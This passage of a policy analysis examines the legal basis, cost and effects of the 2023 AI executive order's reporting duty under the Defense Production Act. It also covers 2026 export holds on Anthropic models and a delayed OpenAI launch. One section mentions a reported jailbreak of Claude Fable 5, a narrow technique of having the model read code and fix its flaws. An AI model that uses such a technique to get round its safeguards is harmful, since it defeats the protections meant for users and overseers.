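Section 4.2(a) most resembled a license in its timing, because companies had to report training they had only planned. A developer might therefore have had to notify the government before starting a training run, but it did not have to wait for an answer. Under the proposed BIS rule, the agency would have replied to a notice with a list of questions, and the company could have kept training while it answered them. Chilson, who opposed the order, summarized section 4.2 for Congress by listing the information companies had to provide, and did not mention any approval requirement.

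In a letter that Chilson quotes, the attorneys general read the order more broadly, describing a duty "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". But the interim requirement covered only tests that a company had already run. A compulsory test before release would have been a step toward requiring permission, but the order set no passing score, so the company would still have decided whether to release.

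An executive order cannot give officials more power than the statute it rests on, so any power to refuse permission would have to come from the DPA itself. Section 705 of the act allows the president to demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and property, take sworn testimony, and issue subpoenas that a federal court can enforce. Some of these powers are more intrusive than anything in section 4.2 of the order, which called for information, reports and records. But they are all powers to gather information, and none lets the president forbid a company to make or sell a product.

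Section 706 of the act allows the government to ask a court for an injunction against anyone who violates the act or is about to. For an AI developer, the violation would have been a failure to report, so the obvious remedy was an order to report. A government lawyer might have asked the judge to halt training until the company complied, but the judge would have decided whether to do so, and the company could have ended the halt by reporting.

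Title I of the DPA, which Section 4.2 did not draw on, comes closer to a power of refusal. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the laws that a president might use to license AI without new legislation. Bullock and colleagues suggested that under Title I the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of frontier models. They called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thought it unlikely, since no administration had used it to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War. They concluded that existing laws could not support a full licensing system for AI.

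The penalty also differed from one for operating without a license. Section 705 punishes a willful failure to do what the government has required under it. Suppose two companies each trained a model with twice the threshold amount of computing, and one reported it while the other deliberately hid it. Only the second would have committed an offense, by hiding the training run, and nothing in section 705 would have made its model illegal to sell.

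The maximum fine, which Congress raised from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992, was tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The prison term of up to a year was a more serious threat to executives. So was contempt of court for a company that defied a judge's order to obey a subpoena. The word "willfully" allows for honest mistakes, such as a wrong estimate of a training run's size. The same maximum fine and prison term applied to anyone who willfully disclosed a company's confidential report.

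Section 4.2 required advance notice, as a licensing system would, but it gave nobody the power to refuse permission, so it was not a license. Most of the serious critics had predicted a license rather than claimed that one already existed. The test cannot settle whether that prediction was right, but it does show that officials would have needed another source of power to impose a license.

### Whether the DPA allowed even the reports

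Critics also said that the government was doing all this without Congress. If the DPA did not authorize the reporting duty, they were right from the first day, whether or not licensing followed. The order cites the act as a whole without naming a section. Chilson inferred from the wording that it relied on section 705, as did Bullock and colleagues.

Chilson gave three reasons why the DPA could not support section 4.2. First, he argued that the act's purpose is to spur production for defense. He said the government mostly uses section 705 for surveys that show where it should pay for new capacity, while section 4.2 would, if anything, discourage production by placing extra duties on the biggest models. Section 4.2 also applied to companies that might have no government contract. Second, he argued that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it at the time,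 and that a president could not use a general statute to act before Congress did. Third, he called the DPA an emergency power and said there was no emergency, because the United States led the world in AI and its military had no shortage of it.

Bullock and colleagues call the arguments about production and emergency "legally dubious" in a memorandum published four months later by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. Section 705 does not mention an emergency. It lets the president seek whatever information he finds necessary or appropriate to administer the act, so at most the information must bear on national defense. A White House science council had already listed next-generation AI and safe or secure AI among technologies that could matter to national security.

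The memorandum treats safety testing as part of producing a sophisticated product, just like molding its parts. BIS had asked about such things before. Its 2018 study of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, has more than ten pages on what they paid for physical and computer security. The Commerce Department had already assessed the American AI industry once, in 1994.

The DPA's text supports the memorandum on emergencies, because its statement of policy includes meeting defense requirements in peacetime as well as in a national emergency. Chilson's constitutional objection adds little by itself. If the DPA covered the reports, Congress had already authorized them in 1950. Otherwise, they were unlawful whether or not Congress was considering AI bills.

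Ashley Mehra, then a second-year student at Yale Law School, made a more careful case against the order in the month it ended. Mehra's brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), accepted that section 705 is broad and that the president had "plausibly" drawn on it. But it argued that the president has discretion only in administering the act, and that the act exists to keep goods and services available for national defense. The act defines national defense as a list of programs, including military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

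BIS could answer this by citing the 2003 addition on industry studies, since it presented the AI reports as another such survey. That answer is hard to reconcile with Mehra's reading. She argued that presidents had used the DPA to address shortages and other tangible needs, and that AI was not in short supply. By her figure, the AI market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order. To her, the reports looked like preparation for future regulation. The administration had given some support to that view by calling the companies' 2023 promises a first step toward binding obligations.

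Her account of the order's purpose is weaker. She based it largely on the general opening passages about fraud, bias and lost jobs, and concluded that the order had too little to do with defense. The reporting duty itself applied to models that could help people make weapons or attack computer networks, and BIS's draft, published four months before her brief, was mostly about military suppliers. She also read the DPA more narrowly than recent presidents of both parties have used it. She thought Trump went too far when he used it to keep meat plants open during the pandemic, as did Biden when he used it to speed up baby formula production.

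Mehra then described an order that she thought would be lawful. The president would have to show a clear connection between the order and the purposes of the statute he relied on, a rule she took from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton on government purchasing. An AI order would also have to address specific threats and tangible defense needs. She expected courts to defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security weaknesses in order to guard against foreign adversaries. In effect, she conceded that a president could use the DPA to demand some of the same information from the same companies if he gave better reasons and asked for less.

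She also raised the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in vague statutory language. She acknowledged that courts have traditionally applied it to agency regulations, but thought they might extend it to executive orders that tell agencies what to do. She had no dollar figure for the burden on companies and argued instead that disclosures would probably need specialized staff and might delay products. If the reports turned out to cost little, this argument would be much weaker.

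In the Institute's memorandum, Bullock and colleagues dismissed most of the critics' objections, but they saw a possible problem of executive overreach in the indefinite duty to report, the feature Chilson and Mace had complained about most. Earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a particular time, and Bullock and colleagues found an ongoing duty "unusual". They recalled that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed the DPA's renewal in 1992, had objected to the peacetime collection of industry data as an intrusion on the Americans who own and work in the nation's businesses, though his remark does not bind any court.

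A court might also have considered two conditions in section 705. Before the government uses the power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. BIS could easily have met the second condition, because no agency kept records of private training plans. The first would have been harder to meet, because the survey had no end date and BIS reserved the right to ask about further topics.

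No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Nobody had challenged section 4.2 in court by July 2024, according to Bullock and colleagues, and Mehra was still discussing a challenge as a hypothetical in January 2025. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation did sue, but over government records. Congress would also have had a chance to intervene, because it had last renewed the DPA in 2019, for six years, and the act was due to expire in September 2025. Mace's complaint that the new powers had no sunset was therefore true of the order but not of the DPA, although section 705 lets a president go on demanding information for two years after the act expires.

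### A voluntary review in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI. It opens by praising his administration for removing the constraints that the previous administration had placed on AI developers. It then sets up a review of the most capable new models before their release.

The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, designates models as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of how well they can carry out or assist advanced cyber operations. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their own defenses. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days because the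 partners get access first.

Biden's order set a compute threshold, so a developer could work out for itself whether it had to report. Under the 2026 order, it has to ask the NSA, but the test is based on what a model can do, which is more closely related than compute to the danger the government is worried about.

Companies were concerned about how long even a voluntary review would take. *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, from the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, reports that the draft order had allowed up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

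Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models.

The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes. The order's general provisions leave intact any authority that agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department, for instance, kept its power over exports.

### The holds on Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

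Commerce used that power ten days later. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

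The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow technique, amounting to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor weaknesses. Anthropic thought that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, and because the letter was secret, outsiders could not check its account against the government's.

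The legal basis for the Anthropic order was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an analysis on the law and national security website Just Security, explains that the act lets the Commerce Department "inform" a company by private letter that it needs an export license for a given activity. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about sales to China. The analysis calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

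Bullock and colleagues had described this route two years earlier. Their memorandum explains that showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is why the order applied even inside Anthropic's own offices. A letter of this kind also takes effect without the public comment period that a regulation needs. Nvidia received such a letter on August 26, 2022, and immediately needed a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia. Bullock and colleagues suggested that Commerce could in theory use export controls to license AI models as well. They saw free speech as the main legal obstacle, since courts in the 1990s had struck down export rules against publishing encryption software, but thought this was usually no problem for software that a company keeps private.

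The controls lasted until June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted 18 days after the model's withdrawal. Mythos 5 had returned the week before, but only for a group of organizations that the government had approved.

Commerce dropped the "licence requirement" after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. GovCon Wire reports that one of the four commitments concerned pre-release access and evaluation. Anthropic had already worked with the government on tests of Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. But the company, which wanted its product back, had now promised the kind of access that the June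 2 order had left voluntary.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI told the government about its plans and the model's capabilities before introducing the model on June 26. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch for that day. On July 8, the administration was reported to have cleared a broad launch. Altman's statement provides the developer's original schedule, which is usually missing from claims that the government delayed a model. The public waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

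### The charge of de facto licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He says the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it. The government's request to OpenAI may have been formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

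| | Section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409 | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed beforehand | No, only notice | No | Yes, for access by any foreign national | Not under any published rule |
| Power to refuse | None | None | Commerce could withhold a license | None stated, but OpenAI waited for clearance |
| Penalty for going ahead | None if the company reported | None | Penalties under export law | None stated |

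By this test, the letter to Anthropic imposed a license. It covered two models that were already in use, so it acted first as a recall and then as a permit requirement. The rule was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

The OpenAI case is harder to classify. The company described the request as part of its continuing contact with the government, and there is no public evidence that anyone threatened it. Conner infers the pressure from the timing, because the request came two weeks after Commerce had acted against OpenAI's main rival. The inference is reasonable, but a company might also agree to a short delay because it shares the government's worry or wants its goodwill.

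The Center for American Progress objects to the secrecy and lack of limits around this power, but not to the power itself. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what a developer must do to pass. Conner also distrusts this president in particular. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and sought to designate it a supply chain risk, and he thinks officials could use secret reviews to reward friends or demand changes to models' outputs. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review.

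Anthropic took a similar position on the day its models became unavailable. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute, and that the process in this case had not met that standard.

The administration does not seem to have answered the Center directly. The closest it came in public was when the controls ended and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. On this account, officials found a security problem and solved it with the company. The administration could also reply to Conner's claim that its actions contradict section 3(c). Strictly they do not, because the license requirement came from export law, which the section's disclaimer never covered. But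 neither reply answers his main complaint, that officials now decide about individual models by undisclosed standards.

### Whether this bears out the critics of the 2023 order

Critics of Biden's order had warned that officials would come to control AI releases without a new act of Congress, and in June 2026 officials did. The OpenAI case looks very much like the informal approval that the attorneys general and Thierer feared. Thierer's remark that the sword need not fall fits OpenAI's position after June 12 fairly well.

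Their account of how it would happen was less accurate. They expected a reporting duty to gradually become an approval requirement, but by June 12, 2026, that duty had been gone for 508 days. Officials knew about Fable because Anthropic had let them help test its safeguards, not because of reports under section 4.2. Anthropic believes that somebody then shared a possible jailbreak with them. The power to refuse came from a 2018 export law that was in force the whole time Biden's order was in effect, so Commerce could have sent the same letter if that order had never existed.

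Mythos is a simpler explanation for the events of 2026 than the order, though the order may have accustomed officials to treating frontier models as a matter of national security. The Center for American Progress traces those events to April, when Anthropic announced that the model had exceptional hacking abilities. The announcement would have alarmed even a government with no earlier habit of collecting reports.

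The critics have better evidence in the "AI diffusion" rule, a set of export controls from Biden's Commerce Department. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind it, saying it would have stifled innovation. The rule suggests that the Biden administration wanted more than reports and was willing to use licensing powers it already had. But this rule also rested on export controls, so it did not depend on the DPA or on anything a developer had filed under section 4.2.

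Defenders of the 2023 order could draw the opposite lesson. Just Security suggests that a government unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with private, one-off directives like the one to Anthropic. With regular reports and agreed tests, officials might have raised their worries about Fable before it had hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's experience gives this idea only limited support, because Commerce sent the letter even though the government had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch.

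## Who had to report and what it cost them

Section 4.2 gave officials no power to delay a model, so its direct burden on developers was gathering information and answering questions. BIS announced only one set of questions while the order was in force, the survey of January 26, 2024. Trade groups argued over a heavier requirement, quarterly notices, which never got past the draft stage.

### The January 2024 survey

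On the day BIS issued the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford event that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*). The order's interim thresholds limited this duty to the very largest models, although her words, taken literally, would also have covered small models that a university laboratory can train. Raimondo told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond and that any that did not want to comply would be "a red flag for me" (Shepardson, 2024). If the 30 days began on January 26, answers were due by February 25.

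BIS does not seem to have published the questionnaire. It wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the survey had gathered information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", which suggests it asked about training plans, the protection of model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. BIS chose the recipients for their work on models, so a company that owned a huge cluster and only rented it out may never have received the survey, even though the order also required that company to report its cluster. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) also said that model developers had to provide the cluster reports.

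The number of companies that received the survey is unknown. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, mentions only "select companies". Stanford HAI, which tracked how agencies carried out the order, noted that Commerce had not said which companies had to comply, and it had found no further evidence by May 31, 2024. Two months later, Holmes (2024) filed a public records request, *AI disclosures*, for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company had submitted under section 4.2. Those six are the obvious candidates, but Holmes chose the names himself. He sent the request to NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and none of the companies' reports seem to have become public.

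In October 2024 the Department of Commerce announced that developers had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It did not say how many had replied or whether anyone had refused. BIS had written a month earlier that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so few finished models, if any, can have been large enough for the order to require their test results. Companies had probably also reported results for smaller models, or for large ones they had not yet released.

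The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its January survey a "pilot survey" when it announced the draft regulation, but the survey was mandatory. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, the bureau's 2025 request to continue such surveys, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", presumably the same survey, as completed. BIS typically delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after another agency asks for a study. On that schedule, the AI report would have been due around the time Trump revoked the order or some months later. No public version seems to have appeared.

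### Which models passed 10^26 operations

To support its remark about models in use, BIS cited an April 2024 survey of large models by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing developers use. Most developers no longer publish that figure, so Epoch estimates it from whatever they disclose about chips, training time or model size. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more. The figure for Llama 3.1 is more certain because Meta published it.

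| Model | Announced | Training compute, in operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | About 5 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | About 4 × 10^26 | 4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

Epoch estimates that no model released before January 20, 2025, exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok 3, which Epoch estimates did exceed it, came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later, and Epoch thinks it also exceeded the threshold, though with less certainty. Epoch's estimates put the threshold at about five times the computation used to train GPT-4, whereas the press coverage of Raimondo's announcement had cited a congressional report suggesting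 that it was only slightly higher.

The duty applied to more models than the release dates suggest, because companies had to report training they were planning or carrying out. In early January 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced that Grok 3 had finished the main stage of its training, so that run took place while the order was in force. OpenAI must also have done much of its work on GPT-4.5 in 2024. At least one of the two companies, and probably both, therefore had a reportable training run under the order, although they released the models only after the duty ended. Whether they reported these runs is not public.

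The threshold could also miss dangerous models. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out in January 2024 that a model can be dangerous without passing a compute threshold. This was a serious gap for a government that wanted to know about dangerous capabilities. It also meant that developers of smaller general models, however capable, had no training run to report.

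### What a reportable cluster looked like

The order could also apply to companies because of their hardware. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a reportable model within a few weeks. The number of chips in such a cluster depends on the numerical precision of their calculations.

A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations it can do per second. Nvidia's specifications for the H100, the chip that most American developers were buying in 2023 and 2024, list about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Reaching 10^20 operations a second would therefore take about 101,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic or 51,000 in 8-bit. Sparsity, a shortcut that skips calculations with zeros, doubles the advertised speed again.

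| Nvidia chip | Chips needed, 16-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 320,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 101,000 | 51,000 | 25,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 44,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |

The order did not specify which column applied. The proposed BIS rule excluded sparsity, which ruled out the last column, but it did not choose between 16 and 8 bits. Both texts counted "integer or floating-point operations" and referred to speed "for AI training". In 2024, AI training mostly used 16-bit arithmetic, but 8-bit training was becoming practical. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the calculations in training a large model it released that December.

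The ambiguity mattered in at least one case. In September 2024 xAI switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its theoretical maximum was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, one percent short of the threshold, but nearly twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. Each of the two 24,576-H100 clusters that Meta announced that March fell just short even with 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity.

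BIS did clear up another ambiguity, which was how to count operations. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and the draft counted each multiply-and-add pair as two operations, as chipmakers do. Counting each pair as one would have doubled every number in the table.

At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, 101,000 H100s cost about $2.5 billion, excluding the building, network and electricity. A company could reach the model threshold with far fewer chips. 16,000 H100s, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, would perform 10^26 operations in six months at 40 percent of full speed, which is typical for large training runs. The two thresholds could therefore apply to different companies. Because so few models were near 10^26 operations, BIS's upper estimate of 15 companies probably depended heavily on clusters and planned training.

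### The quarterly cycle in the proposed BIS rule

Under the draft, notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and each covered the next six months, so a company would normally have reported the same planned training run twice. According to a client note by the law firm Steptoe (2024), the notice could be fairly general and had no set format, because BIS would ask for the details afterwards.

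Most of the work would have come from answering those questions. If a company had sent its notice on April 15 and BIS had replied the same day, the answers would have been due on May 15. If BIS found them incomplete, the company would have had 14 days, until May 29, to submit a corrected version, and BIS could have repeated this step until it was satisfied. Clarifying questions would have added seven days, though the company could have asked for more time. With one correction and one round of clarifying questions, the exchange would have ended on June 5, 51 days after the notice and 40 days before the next one was due.

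Companies would also have had to keep filing after the work ended. If the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, a company that trained one reportable model from August to October of that year would have sent notices in April, July and October 2025 and January 2026. It would then have sent seven quarterly affirmations that it had nothing to report, the last in October 2027. Three months of training would thus have led to eleven filings over two and a half years, although seven would have been short emails.

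The draft covered American companies and their foreign branches. Steptoe noted that it did not mention foreign subsidiaries and concluded that they were probably exempt. A subsidiary, unlike a branch, is a separate company under the law of the country where it is registered. An American developer might therefore have avoided some reports by having a foreign subsidiary conduct the training. But it would have needed tens of thousands of chips abroad, and any American citizen who personally conducted the training run could still have had to report it.

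### The price of 5,000 hours

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was "aggregated across all new respondents", so the average per company depends on the number of companies, which BIS put at zero to 15. The table shows the cost at two hourly rates. BIS used the lower rate, $57.78, in its 2025 paperwork, basing it on the starting salary of a GS-13, an experienced federal employee. That is far too low for senior AI engineers and outside lawyers, so the higher rate is an assumed $300.

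| Companies reporting | Hours each per year | Cost each at $57.78 an hour | Cost each at $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $19,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $58,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | $289,000 | $1.5 million |

The total for all companies is about $289,000 at the lower rate and $1.5 million at the higher. By "new," BIS probably meant every company that would report under the new rule. If it meant only companies that had not answered the January survey, updates from earlier respondents would add to the total.

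The estimate of 333 hours a year for each AI developer was already high compared with those for the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) other surveys. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a BIS notice that covers its industry surveys as a group, estimates that 28,000 companies a year will spend an average of 11 hours each, so an AI developer would have spent 30 times as long. Part of the difference comes from reporting four times a year, but even one quarter's share, 83 hours, is more than seven times the average. BIS's ordinary questionnaires are mostly spreadsheets with drop-down menus, which companies fill in with figures they already keep on staff, sales and suppliers. A red-team result takes much more explaining, and a specialist has to decide what to include.

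Developers never bore this annual cost, because the rule never took effect. They only had to answer the January survey and any updates that Commerce collected later. No company seems to have published the hours it spent. At $300 an hour, a survey of the usual BIS length would have cost $3,300 to complete, and one that took as many hours as the draft estimated for a full year would have cost $100,000. Even if 15 companies had each spent the larger sum, the total would have been $1.5 million.

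A training run at the threshold costs far more. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run costs $140 million. GPT-4's training cost was of the same order, at more than $100 million according to Sam Altman, though it used older chips and about a fifth of the operations. The $140 million excludes researchers' salaries and the failed experiments that precede a successful run.

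One company's share of the estimated burden, $100,000, is 0.07 percent of $140 million. With only five companies reporting, the percentage rises to 0.2. In January 2024, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the requirement proportionate because companies were spending "many billions on AI training". These figures support his view on cost.

### What industry objected to

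CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, filed the fullest industry response on October 11, 2024. It supported the aim of safe and reliable models and did not ask BIS to drop the rule. It asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

The two requests are linked because, with 60 days for the first answers and the draft's other deadlines unchanged, the exchange that began on April 15 could have lasted until July 5, ten days before the next notice. CCIA also warned that BIS would struggle to review so much material so often. If BIS fell behind, the government would gain little from the extra reports, but companies would still have to pay to prepare them. But annual reports would have missed much of what the government wanted to know, since a company can plan, train and release a model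 within a year.

CCIA also argued that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but offered no figure of its own. It could have cited a higher average, because it reached 333 by dividing the total among 15 companies, the most that BIS expected. BIS also had little basis for a precise number, because it had not yet written the questions and the draft allowed it to ask about subjects beyond those it listed. The Institute for Law & AI described the resulting powers to gather information as "extremely broad and flexible". CCIA reasonably asked BIS to draw up the standard questions in an open consultation, which is close to BIS's usual practice of testing draft surveys on companies in the industry.

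The trade association also found the definition of a training run unclear. The draft counted later fine-tuning as training but did not say when it belonged to the same run. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it a few months later. It would have to report if these counted as one run, because the total exceeds 10^26, but not if they counted as two. CCIA wanted BIS to list the activities that did not count and to adopt a common method of measuring compute, and it suggested principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers. An unclear definition costs even exempt companies money, because their lawyers have to work out whether they must report.

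CCIA also complained that a company might have to describe the same cluster in detail every quarter merely because it was still running. BIS had largely dealt with this in its explanation of the rule, where it promised that companies with no changes could send a simple notification. But the regulatory text did not include that option, so CCIA had reason to ask for it.

CCIA wanted BIS to explain how it would keep the reports confidential, to collect no more than it needed, and to provide something safer than email. The draft required email only for the quarterly notices, and later instructions would say how to submit the detailed answers. Even a notice could reveal that a company was about to train a very large model, which would interest competitors. CCIA also sought an explicit exemption from public records requests. The DPA already restricted disclosure, so an exemption would mainly have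 removed doubt.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which had sued in January for records about the order, called on BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected to the burden on developers and the threat to proprietary information, and said the rule could stifle innovation.

Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, argued on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, that BIS should instead ask for more. He proposed broader quarterly reports on red-team testing and safety practices, a confidential channel for company employees, and a chip registry to track large concentrations of computing hardware. The registry would probably have added more work than anything CCIA complained about.

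### How wrong the estimate would have to be

Even if BIS badly underestimated the hours, as CCIA argued, a company would have to spend $1.4 million a year on the paperwork, or about 4,700 hours at $300 each, for it to reach one percent of the cost of a $140 million training run. That is 14 times BIS's average per company if 15 companies reported, but less than five times the average if five did. An error of that size is possible for a new kind of survey. Reaching ten percent would take 47,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 20 people, to describe plans and tests that the company's staff already knew about, and nothing in the draft makes that likely.

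Besides costing money, the reports would have taken up specialists' time. The 333 hours amount to about eight weeks of one person's full-time work, and 1,000 hours to about half a year. This would hardly disrupt a large developer if lawyers, managers and engineers shared the work, but it would be more disruptive if two or three testers had to do most of it just before a release.

Steptoe pointed to a cost that BIS's estimate leaves out. The firm thought companies might choose to review their security and testing in response to the questions, since their answers could influence future policy, and suggested they consider doing so before the rule became final. A developer that finds a weakness while answering the questions may spend far more on fixing it than on completing the form. By the strict definition, this is regulatory drag if the company would not otherwise have spent the money. The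 spending also improves security, and the leading developers had already promised to protect their unreleased weights.

A company would have lost money on idle chips only if it had chosen to stop training while it answered questions, but that loss would have exceeded any plausible cost of paperwork. At $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 101,000 H100s costs about $200,000 an hour to run, so the estimated $100,000 a year for one company's reporting would run it for about half an hour. Leaving the cluster idle for a day would have cost $4.8 million, more than three times the estimated annual reporting cost for all 15 companies together.

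## Whether any training run or release was delayed while the order stood

A delay of even a few days would have cost a developer more than a year of paperwork would. Any delay should show in the dates when companies released models and switched on clusters. The table lists the main American model releases while the order was in force.

| Public release | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | OpenAI |
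| February 8, 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google |
| March 4, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| July 23, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta |
| August 13, 2024 | Grok-2 (beta) | xAI |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| October 22, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic |
| December 5, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
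| December 11, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Google |

The intervals between OpenAI's entries shrank from 189 days to 122 and then 84. Anthropic's were 108 and 124 days. These intervals don't suggest that developers were waiting for officials, but they can't rule out delay, because each model might have come out sooner without the order. Identifying a delay requires knowing when the company originally planned to release the model.

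The order could also have made companies train smaller models, as Chilson had warned. If it had, models should cluster just below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but Epoch's estimates show no such cluster. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about half the threshold. The margin of error could put it close to the threshold, but Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was already in training, more than five months before Biden signed the order. xAI and probably OpenAI trained models above the threshold while the duty to report them was in force.

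### Models that came late

Several models missed their expected release dates. Google announced Gemini Ultra on December 6, 2023, but held it back for two months, saying it had to finish safety checks, including external red-teaming, and refine the model further. BIS had not yet sent out its survey when Google made that decision, and Google had promised external red-teaming in July 2023, before the order.

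OpenAI postponed the new voice mode for GPT-4o in June 2024, giving reasons unrelated to reporting to the government. It said it needed another month to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content and to prepare its computers for millions of users.

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, later that year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported in November that Opus beat its predecessor by less than Anthropic had hoped, given its size and cost. OpenAI had similar trouble with Orion, which it eventually released as GPT-4.5. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that at least two large training runs had produced disappointing results and that OpenAI was short of good training data. These accounts came from unnamed insiders, who had little reason to protect the Biden administration by hiding any delay the order caused.

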